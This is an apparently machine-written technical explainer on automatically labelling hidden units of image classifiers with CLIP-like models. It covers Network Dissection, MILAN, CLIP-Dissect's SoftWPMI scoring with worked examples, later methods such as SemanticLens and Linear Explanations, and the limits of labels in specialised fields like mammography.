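# Labelling hidden neurons with CLIP and similar models, and how the labels depend on what those models know

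## Neurons, CLIP and earlier ways of labelling units

Neuron labelling means describing in words what an individual unit in a neural network responds to. A network that classifies photographs contains thousands of units, and what each one does emerges from training. Researchers first wrote the descriptions by hand, after looking through many images for every unit. They began to automate the work in 2017, and since 2022 several automatic methods have used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021 and that scores how well a text fits an image. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used it to label every unit in five layers of a standard image classifier in four minutes, without any labelled data. Labels made this way depend on how well CLIP matches images to words. Where it matches them poorly, as it may for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) or pictures of galaxies, a unit can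 get a wrong label that looks just like a correct one.

### Units, activations and the use of a label

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. This number, the unit's activation, varies from image to image. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the same small filter passes over every position in the picture and produces a grid of numbers called the activation map. Researchers count each filter's channel as one unit, and Oikarinen and Weng average its map to get one activation per image. The average doesn't show where the unit responded or over how large an area, so a unit that responds strongly to one small patch can get the same activation as one that responds weakly everywhere. In other kinds of layer, including those of vision transformers, a unit is one coordinate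 of the list of numbers that the layer outputs.

Labels can help catch shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training images without being part of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a network that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled it 45% of the time. People found that shortcut by studying pictures of what many units jointly represent. If every unit had a written label, they could search for suspicious words instead. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used automatic labels in roughly this way and found units sensitive to faces in networks whose training images had the faces blurred. They also studied a classifier whose training images contained text that happened to accompany certain classes, and made it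 more robust by deleting units that responded to text.

The same check would matter more in medicine. If a network that reads chest X-rays had come to rely on the lettering that one hospital prints on its films, a unit labelled "text" would give a reviewer something to investigate. The label alone would not prove that the diagnosis depends on the unit, so the reviewer would have to switch the unit off and see what changes. A wrong label would lead the reviewer to investigate the wrong feature.

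### How CLIP connects images and words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which is the embedding of that image or text. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so one can compare any image with any text by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(I,T)=\frac{I\cdot T}{\|I\|\,\|T\|},$$

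which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Contrastive training teaches the encoders from the difference between matching and mismatched pairs. It works on a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. For the images, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

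and a second term does the same for the captions, with the sum in the denominator running over images. The temperature $\tau$, itself learned, sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. In a batch of three, say a dog, a car and a lake with a caption each, training pushes three similarities up and the other six down.

CLIP learns fine distinctions between images only through their captions. If two kinds of image have similar captions, or if the training data contain few images of either kind, training does little to separate their embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and never released them, so outsiders cannot count how many of the images were mammograms.

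Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes that a user names, without the user supplying any example images. This is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented embeddings of three numbers, suppose the image's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

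| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| a photo of a lake | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| a photo of a car | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The procedure labels the photograph "dog". It would give the same label to a photograph of a cat whose embedding fell in the same place, because it picks the best match from the available texts and has no option to reject them all.

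### Network Dissection

Before CLIP, labelling neurons automatically required images that people had annotated. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five existing collections into a dataset called Broden. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts of objects, along with some materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, such as those that belong to a lamp, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

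The method asks how well a unit's activity would serve as an outline of each concept. Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map. They find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Then they enlarge each map to the size of the concept outlines and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for unit $k$ on image $x$, which they compare with Broden's mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$ by intersection over union:

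$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label of the highest-scoring one.

That cut-off is low. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the lamps in the dataset cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 28,000 pixels and the score is 0.07, so the unit is labelled a lamp detector, although four fifths of the area where it is most active lies outside any lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This is reassuring for comparing networks, which was their aim, but less so for relying on a single unit's label.

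Network Dissection can only label units with concepts in Broden. As Bau and colleagues point out, a unit that perfectly matches a missing concept will score badly. To add "microcalcification", a tiny calcium deposit that can be an early sign of breast cancer, somebody would have to outline microcalcifications in a set of mammograms. Two extensions from 2020 partly relax this limit. One combines Broden's concepts with logical operators, which produces labels such as "lake or river" but adds no new basic concepts. The other gets its outlines from a segmentation model, a network that divides images into labelled regions. That model needs outlines for its own training, as Oikarinen and Weng note, and it can supply only the concepts it was trained on.

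### MILAN

MILAN, a method by Hernandez and colleagues, describes units in free text instead of choosing labels from a fixed list. One of their examples is "patches of grass near animals", for a unit that does not activate for grass with no animal nearby. MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. To learn how people describe such sets, Hernandez and colleagues showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked what the marked regions had in common. This produced about 60,000 descriptions, three for each of some 20,000 units in seven image networks.

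Two models learn from these descriptions. A captioner estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any unit at all. MILAN takes the 50 or so descriptions that its search of the captioner rates most probable and picks the one with the highest

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

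The second term favours specific descriptions because it adds less to the score of a phrase with a high $p(d)$, meaning one that workers wrote for many kinds of units. At full weight ($\lambda=1$), the term also penalises ordinary words like "the" and the descriptions stop being fluent, so $\lambda$ is kept small.

MILAN can combine words in new ways, so nobody can list everything it misses. But its captioner learned to describe regions only from those 60,000 descriptions, so it can't produce a technical term that no worker used. The workers were not specialists, and every network they described had been trained on either ImageNet (mostly everyday objects and animals) or Places365 (scenes). Even with images of these kinds, MILAN makes mistakes on unfamiliar things. Hernandez and colleagues show it describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and falling back on vague phrases such as "similar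 color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, likewise attributes MILAN's limits on other tasks to the need for this dataset. An equivalent dataset for mammography would require radiologists to describe thousands of units.

### Four ingredients, and coverage

The methods built on CLIP need neither outlines nor descriptions of units. They have four ingredients:

- the target model, the network whose units somebody wants to label;
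- the labelling model, CLIP or a similar pretrained vision-language model;
- the probe images, an unlabelled collection that goes through both models;
- the concept list, the words or phrases from which a label may come.

CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with the concept whose CLIP similarity to the probe images best matches the unit's activations on those images. The images need no concept annotations, so researchers can change the images or the concept list independently. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept list in their main experiments. A concept such as "microcalcification" can be added by typing the word into the list.

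Whether adding a specialist term to the concept list helps depends on how well the labelling model tells the field's images apart and connects them to the field's words. If a mammogram with microcalcifications and one without get nearly the same embedding, no concept list will help, because their similarities to any word will also be nearly the same. If the embeddings differ but the word "microcalcification" lies no closer to the first image than to the second, the model has captured the difference without connecting it to the word. The process still relies on human annotation through the captions that the labelling model learned from, which the person doing the labelling usually can't control.

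Oikarinen and Weng present this dependence as an advantage because anyone can replace CLIP with a better model without changing the algorithm. That seems right for everyday photographs, but it holds for a specialised field only if the new model is better in that field.

### Does a unit have one meaning?

Giving a unit one label makes sense only if it has one main meaning. Bau and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that individual units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and rotated the layer's coordinates at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Concepts therefore line up with single units far more than chance would produce. A unit may still line up with several concepts,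 and Network Dissection keeps only the best match.

Many researchers came to think that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Their standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores each concept as a combination of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger number of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 and split some mixed neurons into features that were each closer to a single concept. Each feature outputs a number for each image, so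 one can label it in the same way as a neuron.

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the originators of the older view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape found in both images, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In the last layer of an improved version of the architecture, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the units easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a sample of 500 did, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,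 objected that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

The other recent results come from language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its illustration comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas a CLIP-based label describes what makes a unit fire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have one dominant role and some have several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that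 neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

For image networks, the new case rests on InceptionV1 and its retrained versions, and Cammarata concedes that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. It is reasonable to start by assuming that each unit in an image classifier has one main meaning, but this may be wrong for any particular unit. A unit with a single meaning can also be hard to label. If the cat-and-car unit really detects V shapes, then "cat" and "car" are both wrong, and finding the right label requires a concept list that includes words for shapes and a labelling model that connects those words to both cats and cars.

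## How CLIP-Dissect turns activations into a label

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, ICLR 2023) labels a unit with the word whose CLIP similarities to the probe images best match the unit's activations on those images. The hardest part is defining "best match", because a unit's few strongest responses are more informative than its thousands of weak ones.

### The three steps

Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the probe images and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ for the concepts on the list. In step one, CLIP produces an embedding $I_i$ for each image and $T_j$ for each concept, and their inner products fill a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns:

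$$P_{i,j}=I_i\cdot T_j.$$

The code that Oikarinen and Weng released scales every embedding to length 1 before computing $P$, so the entries are cosine similarities. Each entry measures how well one concept (the column) fits one image (the row). With the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and a list of 20,000 words, $P$ has a billion entries. The code gives the text encoder each word alone, without a phrase such as "a photo of a", so "crane" gets the same embedding whether it means the bird or the machine.

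Step two runs the same images through the target model. For each image, a summary function $g$ reduces unit $k$'s activation map $A_k(x_i)$ to one number, and these numbers form the unit's activation vector:

$$q_k=[g(A_k(x_1)),\dots,g(A_k(x_N))].$$

By default, $g$ averages over positions, but the code can also take the maximum. For a vision transformer, the code uses the unit's value at the class token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image, so there is no map to average.

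Step three compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and picks the concept with the highest similarity score, $\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)$. A small example with invented numbers shows what the score has to measure.

| Probe image | "heron" | "bird" | "car" | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a heron in shallow water | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 7.0 |
| a gull on a beach | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
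| a parked car | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

The activations match the "heron" column better than the "bird" column, because "bird" also fits the gull, which barely activates the unit.

Many other labelling methods have the same structure. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes them all as a search for the concept most similar to the unit by some measure. Network Dissection also fits this description. It measures similarity by intersection over union and uses human outlines in place of CLIP's numbers.

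### Four ways to score a match

Oikarinen and Weng tried four scores. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and a column of $P$. It labelled units badly, which they suggest is because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 50 images and 0.1 on 50,000 others. In the inner product, the 50 images have a total weight of 250 and the others 5,000, so the label depends mostly on images to which the unit barely responds.

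Rank reorder ignores the size of CLIP's similarities and uses only their order. It takes the unit's activations and hands them out again in CLIP's order, so that the image CLIP ranks highest for the concept gets the largest activation, and so on. If $q'_k$ is the reordered vector, the score is

$$-\|q'_k-q_k\|_p,\qquad p=3,$$

calculated over the 5% of images that activate the unit most. Take three images with activations 9, 5 and 1. A concept that ranks them in the same order leaves the vector unchanged and scores 0, the maximum. A concept that ranks the third image first, the first image second and the second image last produces the vector (5, 1, 9) and scores about −8.6. Order alone does not show whether the concept fits any of the images, since one can rank pictures of cars by how much they resemble herons. Oikarinen and Weng's code has an extra factor, absent from the formula in the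 paper, that favours concepts with a higher average similarity to the unit's top images.

The other two scores come from information theory. Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, compares how probable a concept is for the unit's top images with how probable it is in general. MILAN's score has the same form, but CLIP-Dissect calculates the probabilities directly from $P$. Let $B_k$ be the set of images that activate unit $k$ most. Then

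$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m,q_k)=\log p(t_m\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t_m).$$

SoftWPMI is a version of WPMI in which an image can partly belong to the top set. On units with known correct labels, it was the most accurate of the four on average and cosine similarity was the least, so Oikarinen and Weng used SoftWPMI in their other experiments. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) keeps the three steps and SoftWPMI but replaces CLIP with a labelling model for mammograms.

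### Deriving SoftWPMI

The derivation starts from a single row of $P$. A softmax turns the row's similarities into probabilities that add up to 1 over the concept list:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{aP_{i,j}}}.$$

This is the probability that CLIP would assign to concept $t_m$ if it classified image $x_i$ using the list of concepts. The factor $a$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match, and corresponds to $1/\tau$ in CLIP's training loss.

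WPMI then multiplies these probabilities over the top set to get the probability that every image in it shows the concept:

$$p(t_m\mid B_k)=\prod_{x_i\in B_k}p(t_m\mid x_i).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the softmax denominators add the same amount for every concept. The first term of WPMI therefore ranks concepts by their total CLIP similarity to the unit's top images.

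WPMI requires a decision about how many images belong in $B_k$, and the right number may differ between units. A heron detector may have a few dozen relevant images in the probe set, while a detector of the colour red has thousands. SoftWPMI treats membership as uncertain. Let $m_i$ be the probability that image $x_i$ belongs to the unit's true top set. If it belongs, it contributes the factor $p(t_m\mid x_i)$ to the product. If not, it contributes 1, which changes nothing. The expected factor is

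$$m_i\,p(t_m\mid x_i)+(1-m_i)=1+m_i\,\bigl(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\bigr).$$

On the assumption that memberships are independent of one another, the expected probability for the whole set is the product of these factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_k)]=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[1+m_i\,\bigl(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\bigr)\Bigr].$$

SoftWPMI reduces to WPMI if every $m_i$ is 0 or 1. In WPMI, a single image with a probability near 0 pulls the whole product towards 0. SoftWPMI limits the effect of such a stray image when $m_i$ is below 1, because the image's factor cannot fall below $1-m_i$.

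The remaining term, $p(t_m)$, is the prior: the probability that the concept fits the top set of a unit chosen without regard to what it does. Oikarinen and Weng estimate it by averaging over the set $C$ of all units in the same layer. Writing $B_j$ for the top set of unit $j$,

$$p(t_m)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_j)].$$

The full score is

$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}(t_m,q_k)=\log\mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_k)]-\lambda\log p(t_m).$$

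In the experiments, $a=10$ and $\lambda=1$. Membership depends only on an image's rank. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and it is 0 for all the rest, so the calculation needs only 100 images per unit. For WPMI, Oikarinen and Weng used 28 images, $a=2$ and $\lambda=0.6$, because these settings worked best on the final layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, where units correspond to named classes. Nobody knows whether the same settings are best for hidden layers, which have no correct labels to tune against.

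With $\lambda=1$, the score is the logarithm of a ratio, and a score of 0 means that the concept fits the unit's images and the layer's average top set equally well. CLIP-Dissect can apply the prior at full weight because it chooses from a ready-made list, whereas MILAN cannot because it has to generate fluent sentences.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two images have nonzero membership in a unit's top set, 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, and that the candidate labels are "heron" and "bird". All the numbers in this example are invented.

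| | "heron" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's probability for image 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| CLIP's probability for image 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Factor from image 1 (membership 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Factor from image 2 (membership 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Product of the factors | 0.384 | 0.192 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Score | 1.35 | 0.25 |

The factor of 0.64, for instance, is $1+0.9\times(0.6-1)$. The scores are $\ln(0.384/0.10)\approx1.35$ for "heron" and $\ln(0.192/0.15)\approx0.25$ for "bird", so CLIP-Dissect labels the unit "heron".

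The prior widens the gap here, but it can also change which word scores highest. If the layer contained many more units that respond to herons, the layer average for "heron" might rise to just above 0.30. The score for "heron" would then drop below 0.25 and the label would become "bird", although the unit and its top images were the same as before. A CLIP-Dissect label therefore describes what distinguishes a unit from the others in its layer. This helps when a word fits almost every probe image. If all the probe images are photographs of birds, "bird" will fit every unit's top images about equally well and will score close to 0. It is less helpful when many units in a layer really detect the same thing.

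### How much each image counts

The probabilities in the heron example are far larger than those in practice. Over a list of 20,000 words, the average probability is 1 in 20,000, and with $a=10$ a word whose cosine similarity is 0.1 above a typical word's gets only about 2.7 times that, or 0.00014. Such numbers are much smaller than $1-m_i$, which ranges from 0.002 to 0.03. In that case

$$\log\bigl[(1-m_i)+m_i\,p\bigr]\approx\log(1-m_i)+\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}\,p.$$

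The first term on the right is the same for every concept. The second multiplies CLIP's probability by $m_i/(1-m_i)$, a factor of 499 for the top image and 32 for the hundredth. The top image therefore counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth, even though membership falls only from 0.998 to 0.97.

Oikarinen and Weng softened WPMI because the number of relevant images varies between units, but their rank-based method still gives every unit the same 100 membership values. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so even a perfect detector of one class will have at least 50 images of something else among its top 100. The first 50 images carry more than three quarters of the total weight, which limits the influence of the others. If a unit had only five relevant images, the irrelevant ones would have more influence. Oikarinen and Weng considered deriving membership from the size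 of the activations, which would adapt to each unit, but found that ranks worked best.

Real scores are small because of the same arithmetic. A word would score only about 0.8 if its cosine similarity to a unit's hundred top images were 0.1 higher than its similarity to other units' top images.

### How far to trust the winning score

CLIP-Dissect always picks the concept with the highest score, so it gives every unit a label even when no concept on the list fits well. Oikarinen and Weng looked for a cutoff score that would separate useful labels from the rest. They used ratings from two evaluators, who judged whether the labels of 500 randomly chosen units matched the ten images that activated each unit most, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. Labels that scored above 0.16 on SoftWPMI had an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the others. With this cutoff, 77.8% of units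 in ResNet-50 had a usable label, as did 69.7% in ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on scenes. The score helps identify good labels, but the 0.53 average shows that the cutoff also discards many labels that fit at least partly.

The figure of 0.16 may not suit another network, since scores depend on the concept list, the probe images and the other units in the layer. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, used a threshold that adapts to the model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the winning score over all units to measure how interpretable they are. This average also depends on the labelling model, because a unit that responds to one clear thing will still score poorly if CLIP does not connect that thing to any word on the list.

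A label that is too broad can also score highly, because SoftWPMI does not measure whether the concept appears in images that leave the unit inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a unit that responds to pets. "Animal" describes all of its top images as well as "pet" does, and the two labels differ only on images to which the unit does not respond, such as those of bears and flamingos. The prior helps only if "animal" also fits the top images of many other units in the layer.

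Oikarinen and colleagues tested WPMI as a way of judging labels, using a slightly different version whose prior is the concept's average over the probe images. They took correct concepts and randomly marked extra images as showing each one, doubling the total. A good measure should score the inflated concept lower, but WPMI did so for only 59% of units on average. When they instead removed half of the correct images, its score fell for 96%. They called the overall result borderline because WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others. They did not test SoftWPMI, but it also relies on top images, so a broad label such as "animal" deserves more suspicion than a narrow one such as "heron".

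Labels may also change with the choice of probe images. Yan and colleagues resampled a probe set 100 times, drawing images with replacement, and relabelled units of ResNet-50 each time. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is steadier because it uses where in an image a unit is active. The concept lists may matter too. Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, which mostly contains things people can point to in a picture, so it could not produce "bibliographic".

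Yan and colleagues use this instability to report a set of candidate labels for each unit, large enough to include the winners of at least 95 of the 100 runs. They also prove that, for simpler scores such as intersection over union, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probe images and grows only slowly with the length of the concept list. More probe images therefore make the choice of label more repeatable, but they don't correct CLIP where it matches images to the wrong words.

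### What "zero-shot" and "label-free" mean

CLIP-Dissect is often called zero-shot or label-free because the person running it supplies no labels and trains nothing, but it still relies on supervision from the captions used to train CLIP. People wrote those captions for their own purposes, and were far more likely to describe a photograph as "heron at sunset" than as "grey patch with a diagonal edge". CLIP is therefore better suited to naming objects and scenes than the simple patterns that early layers detect.

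CLIP-Dissect can use CLIP's knowledge to name concepts that appear in none of the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using probe images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is possible because the score is relative. CLIP-Dissect can label a unit "heron" if the images that activate it most are closer to "heron" in CLIP's embedding than the images that activate other units. Network Dissection could not have done this, because it always gives a score of 0 to a concept that is missing from its images.

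The same flexibility makes errors harder to notice. The labels for the other 72 dog units and 37 bird units were wrong, and a person looking at top images of dolphins and dinosaurs would have had little basis for telling correct labels from wrong ones. Units in a hidden layer have no class names to check the labels against.

### Running time

CLIP-Dissect took 3 minutes and 50 seconds to label five layers of ResNet-50 on one Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics processor. These layers contain 3,904 units, so each unit took about 0.06 seconds. Oikarinen and Weng report that MILAN took 55.5 minutes on the same hardware and Network Dissection took more than 4 hours. The extension of Network Dissection that combines concepts with logical operators took far more than 14 hours.

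CLIP-Dissect is fast because each image passes through each model only once, however many units there are. After that, labelling a unit means looking up 100 rows of a matrix. The running times don't count the work of preparing each method, such as training CLIP, outlining the objects in Broden and collecting MILAN's descriptions.

Oikarinen and Weng's code stores the activations and image embeddings on disk, so trying another concept list only requires embedding the new words and repeating step three. Someone who doubts a label can change the concept list, the probe images or the labelling model and see within minutes whether the label changes. Such checks would take days with the slowest of the older methods.

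### Lost positions, and labels that name the whole object

Oikarinen and Weng think the main limitation of CLIP-Dissect, compared with earlier methods, is that it ignores where in the image a unit is active. It averages the unit's activation map, and CLIP gives it only one embedding for the whole image. If a unit responds to a heron's beak, the method can compare the word "beak" only with the entire photograph, including the water and reeds.

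The effect is clearest in early layers. In ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. A third unit responded to white backgrounds, which its label missed. Oikarinen and Weng summarised each activation map in these examples by its maximum, not its average, so averaging can't be the whole explanation for such mistakes.

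A likelier cause is that the part and the whole appear together. If most of the striped things in a probe set are zebras, the top images of a stripe detector are pictures of zebras, and both words fit them. The unit is then labelled "zebra" if CLIP scores that word even slightly higher. The prior may make this worse. Many units in an early layer respond to stripes and colours, so the layer averages for those words are high, and they are penalised more than "zebra", which fits the top images of few other units. Adding striped shirts and awnings to the probe images would help, because "stripes" would still match the unit's top images well while "zebra" would not. People also make some of these mistakes, as the annotators who described the "underwater" unit for MILAN's dataset did.

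CLIP seems to recognise whole objects more readily than their parts. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) mapped which parts of a picture CLIP relied on for a given word. For "motorcycle", CLIP responded strongly but included the rider as part of the machine, while for "person" it barely detected the rider. For "boat", it also relied on the surroundings. The paper concludes that CLIP's image encoder concentrates on the most prominent object together with its context. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP makes poor use of phrases that describe details, such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". When the text contained only such descriptions and no class names, its accuracy at classifying images fell to 15%, although part of that drop is to be expected because many kinds of animal have fluffy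 tails.

CLIP-Dissect can still label simple patterns correctly. In the early layers of the ResNets, it gave labels such as "green", "purple" and "stripes" to units that matched them. It also identified a unit in ResNet-152 that responds to text, which MILAN missed despite having access to the active regions. An object name on an early-layer unit is best read as a clue that the unit responds to something pictures of that object have in common, which may be a colour or a texture.

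Later methods restore information about where in an image a unit is active. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) masks each image so that the regions that matter to the unit stand out. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compares combinations of concepts with the places where a unit is active. For ResNet-50, *SAND* reports the fraction of images generated from a unit's label that ranked among the top 0.1% of inputs for that unit. The average was 0.232 for its own labels and 0.157 for CLIP-Dissect's. The largest gain was in the last of the four layers tested, at 0.381 against 0.228, rather than in the early layers, where textures and colours dominate. In the second layer, the two methods were within the margin of error. Knowing where a unit is active therefore seems to help with units that detect objects as well, perhaps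 because a photograph usually contains several objects and the unit responds to only one of them.

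## Later methods that label units with CLIP-like models

CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with one word from a fixed list, relies on the unit's top 100 images, and compares words with whole photographs. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Some average or subtract CLIP's embeddings, and others replace the list with models that write descriptions. All of them depend on pretrained models, but at different steps.

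### Averaging a unit's top images

SemanticLens represents each unit as a single point in CLIP's embedding space. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a unit most and crop each one to the part responsible. To find that part, they trace the activation back through the target model and discard regions that contribute less than 1% as much as the strongest one. The labelling model embeds the crops, and the average of the embeddings represents the unit:

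$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}I(x),$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$ and $I(x)$ is the embedding of crop $x$. On ImageNet, 30 crops were enough for a stable average. The unit's label is the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to $\vartheta_k$.

If every embedding has length 1, this ranks texts in the same order as averaging their similarities over the crops, which is also how the first term of WPMI ranks them. The substantive differences from CLIP-Dissect are that this method uses crops and has no prior. Without a prior, a unit's label doesn't depend on the rest of its layer, so a heron detector keeps the label "heron" however many other heron detectors there are. But the method also doesn't penalise a word that fits the top images of every unit.

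Dreyer and colleagues subtract from each word's score the unit's similarity to an empty template, such as "a photo of" with no object filled in. As they write the formula, this lowers every word's score for a given unit by the same amount, so the same word still scores highest. But its score may then fall below a threshold under which SemanticLens leaves the unit unlabelled.

The vectors also let a user type any phrase and find the units closest to it, or look for units in one network that have no counterpart in another. Because these comparisons use distances in CLIP's embedding space, two units that respond to different things will look like duplicates if CLIP embeds those things alike. A unit with two meanings is also hard to label, because the average embedding of cat pictures and car pictures may not be close to either "cat" or "car".

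### Fitting the whole activation range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, a unit's top 100 images accounted for 1.5% of its effect, and the top tenth of images for 31%. Each top-100 image therefore accounts for nearly eight times as much of the effect as an average image, but most of the effect comes from the many other images.

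Images that activate a unit less strongly can show a different concept from those that activate it most. One unit in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so methods that use only the top images miss the animals.

Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts that should predict its activation on every image. One unit was described with five concepts. "Fluorescent" had the largest weight, 5.43, and "digital clock" the smallest, 3.36, with "diving", "aquarium" and "darkness" in between. Together they suggest glowing shapes on a dark background, which none of them would convey alone.

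The method first estimates the probability that each concept is present in each image. The labelling model is SigLIP, a CLIP-like model trained to judge each image-text pair separately. With $I_i$ and $T_m$ for the embeddings of image $i$ and concept $m$, the estimate is

$$P_{i,m}=\sigma\bigl(a\,I_i\cdot T_m+ab\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

CLIP-Dissect's softmax makes an image's concept probabilities sum to 1, but here a picture of a dog in the snow can score close to 1 for both "dog" and "snow".

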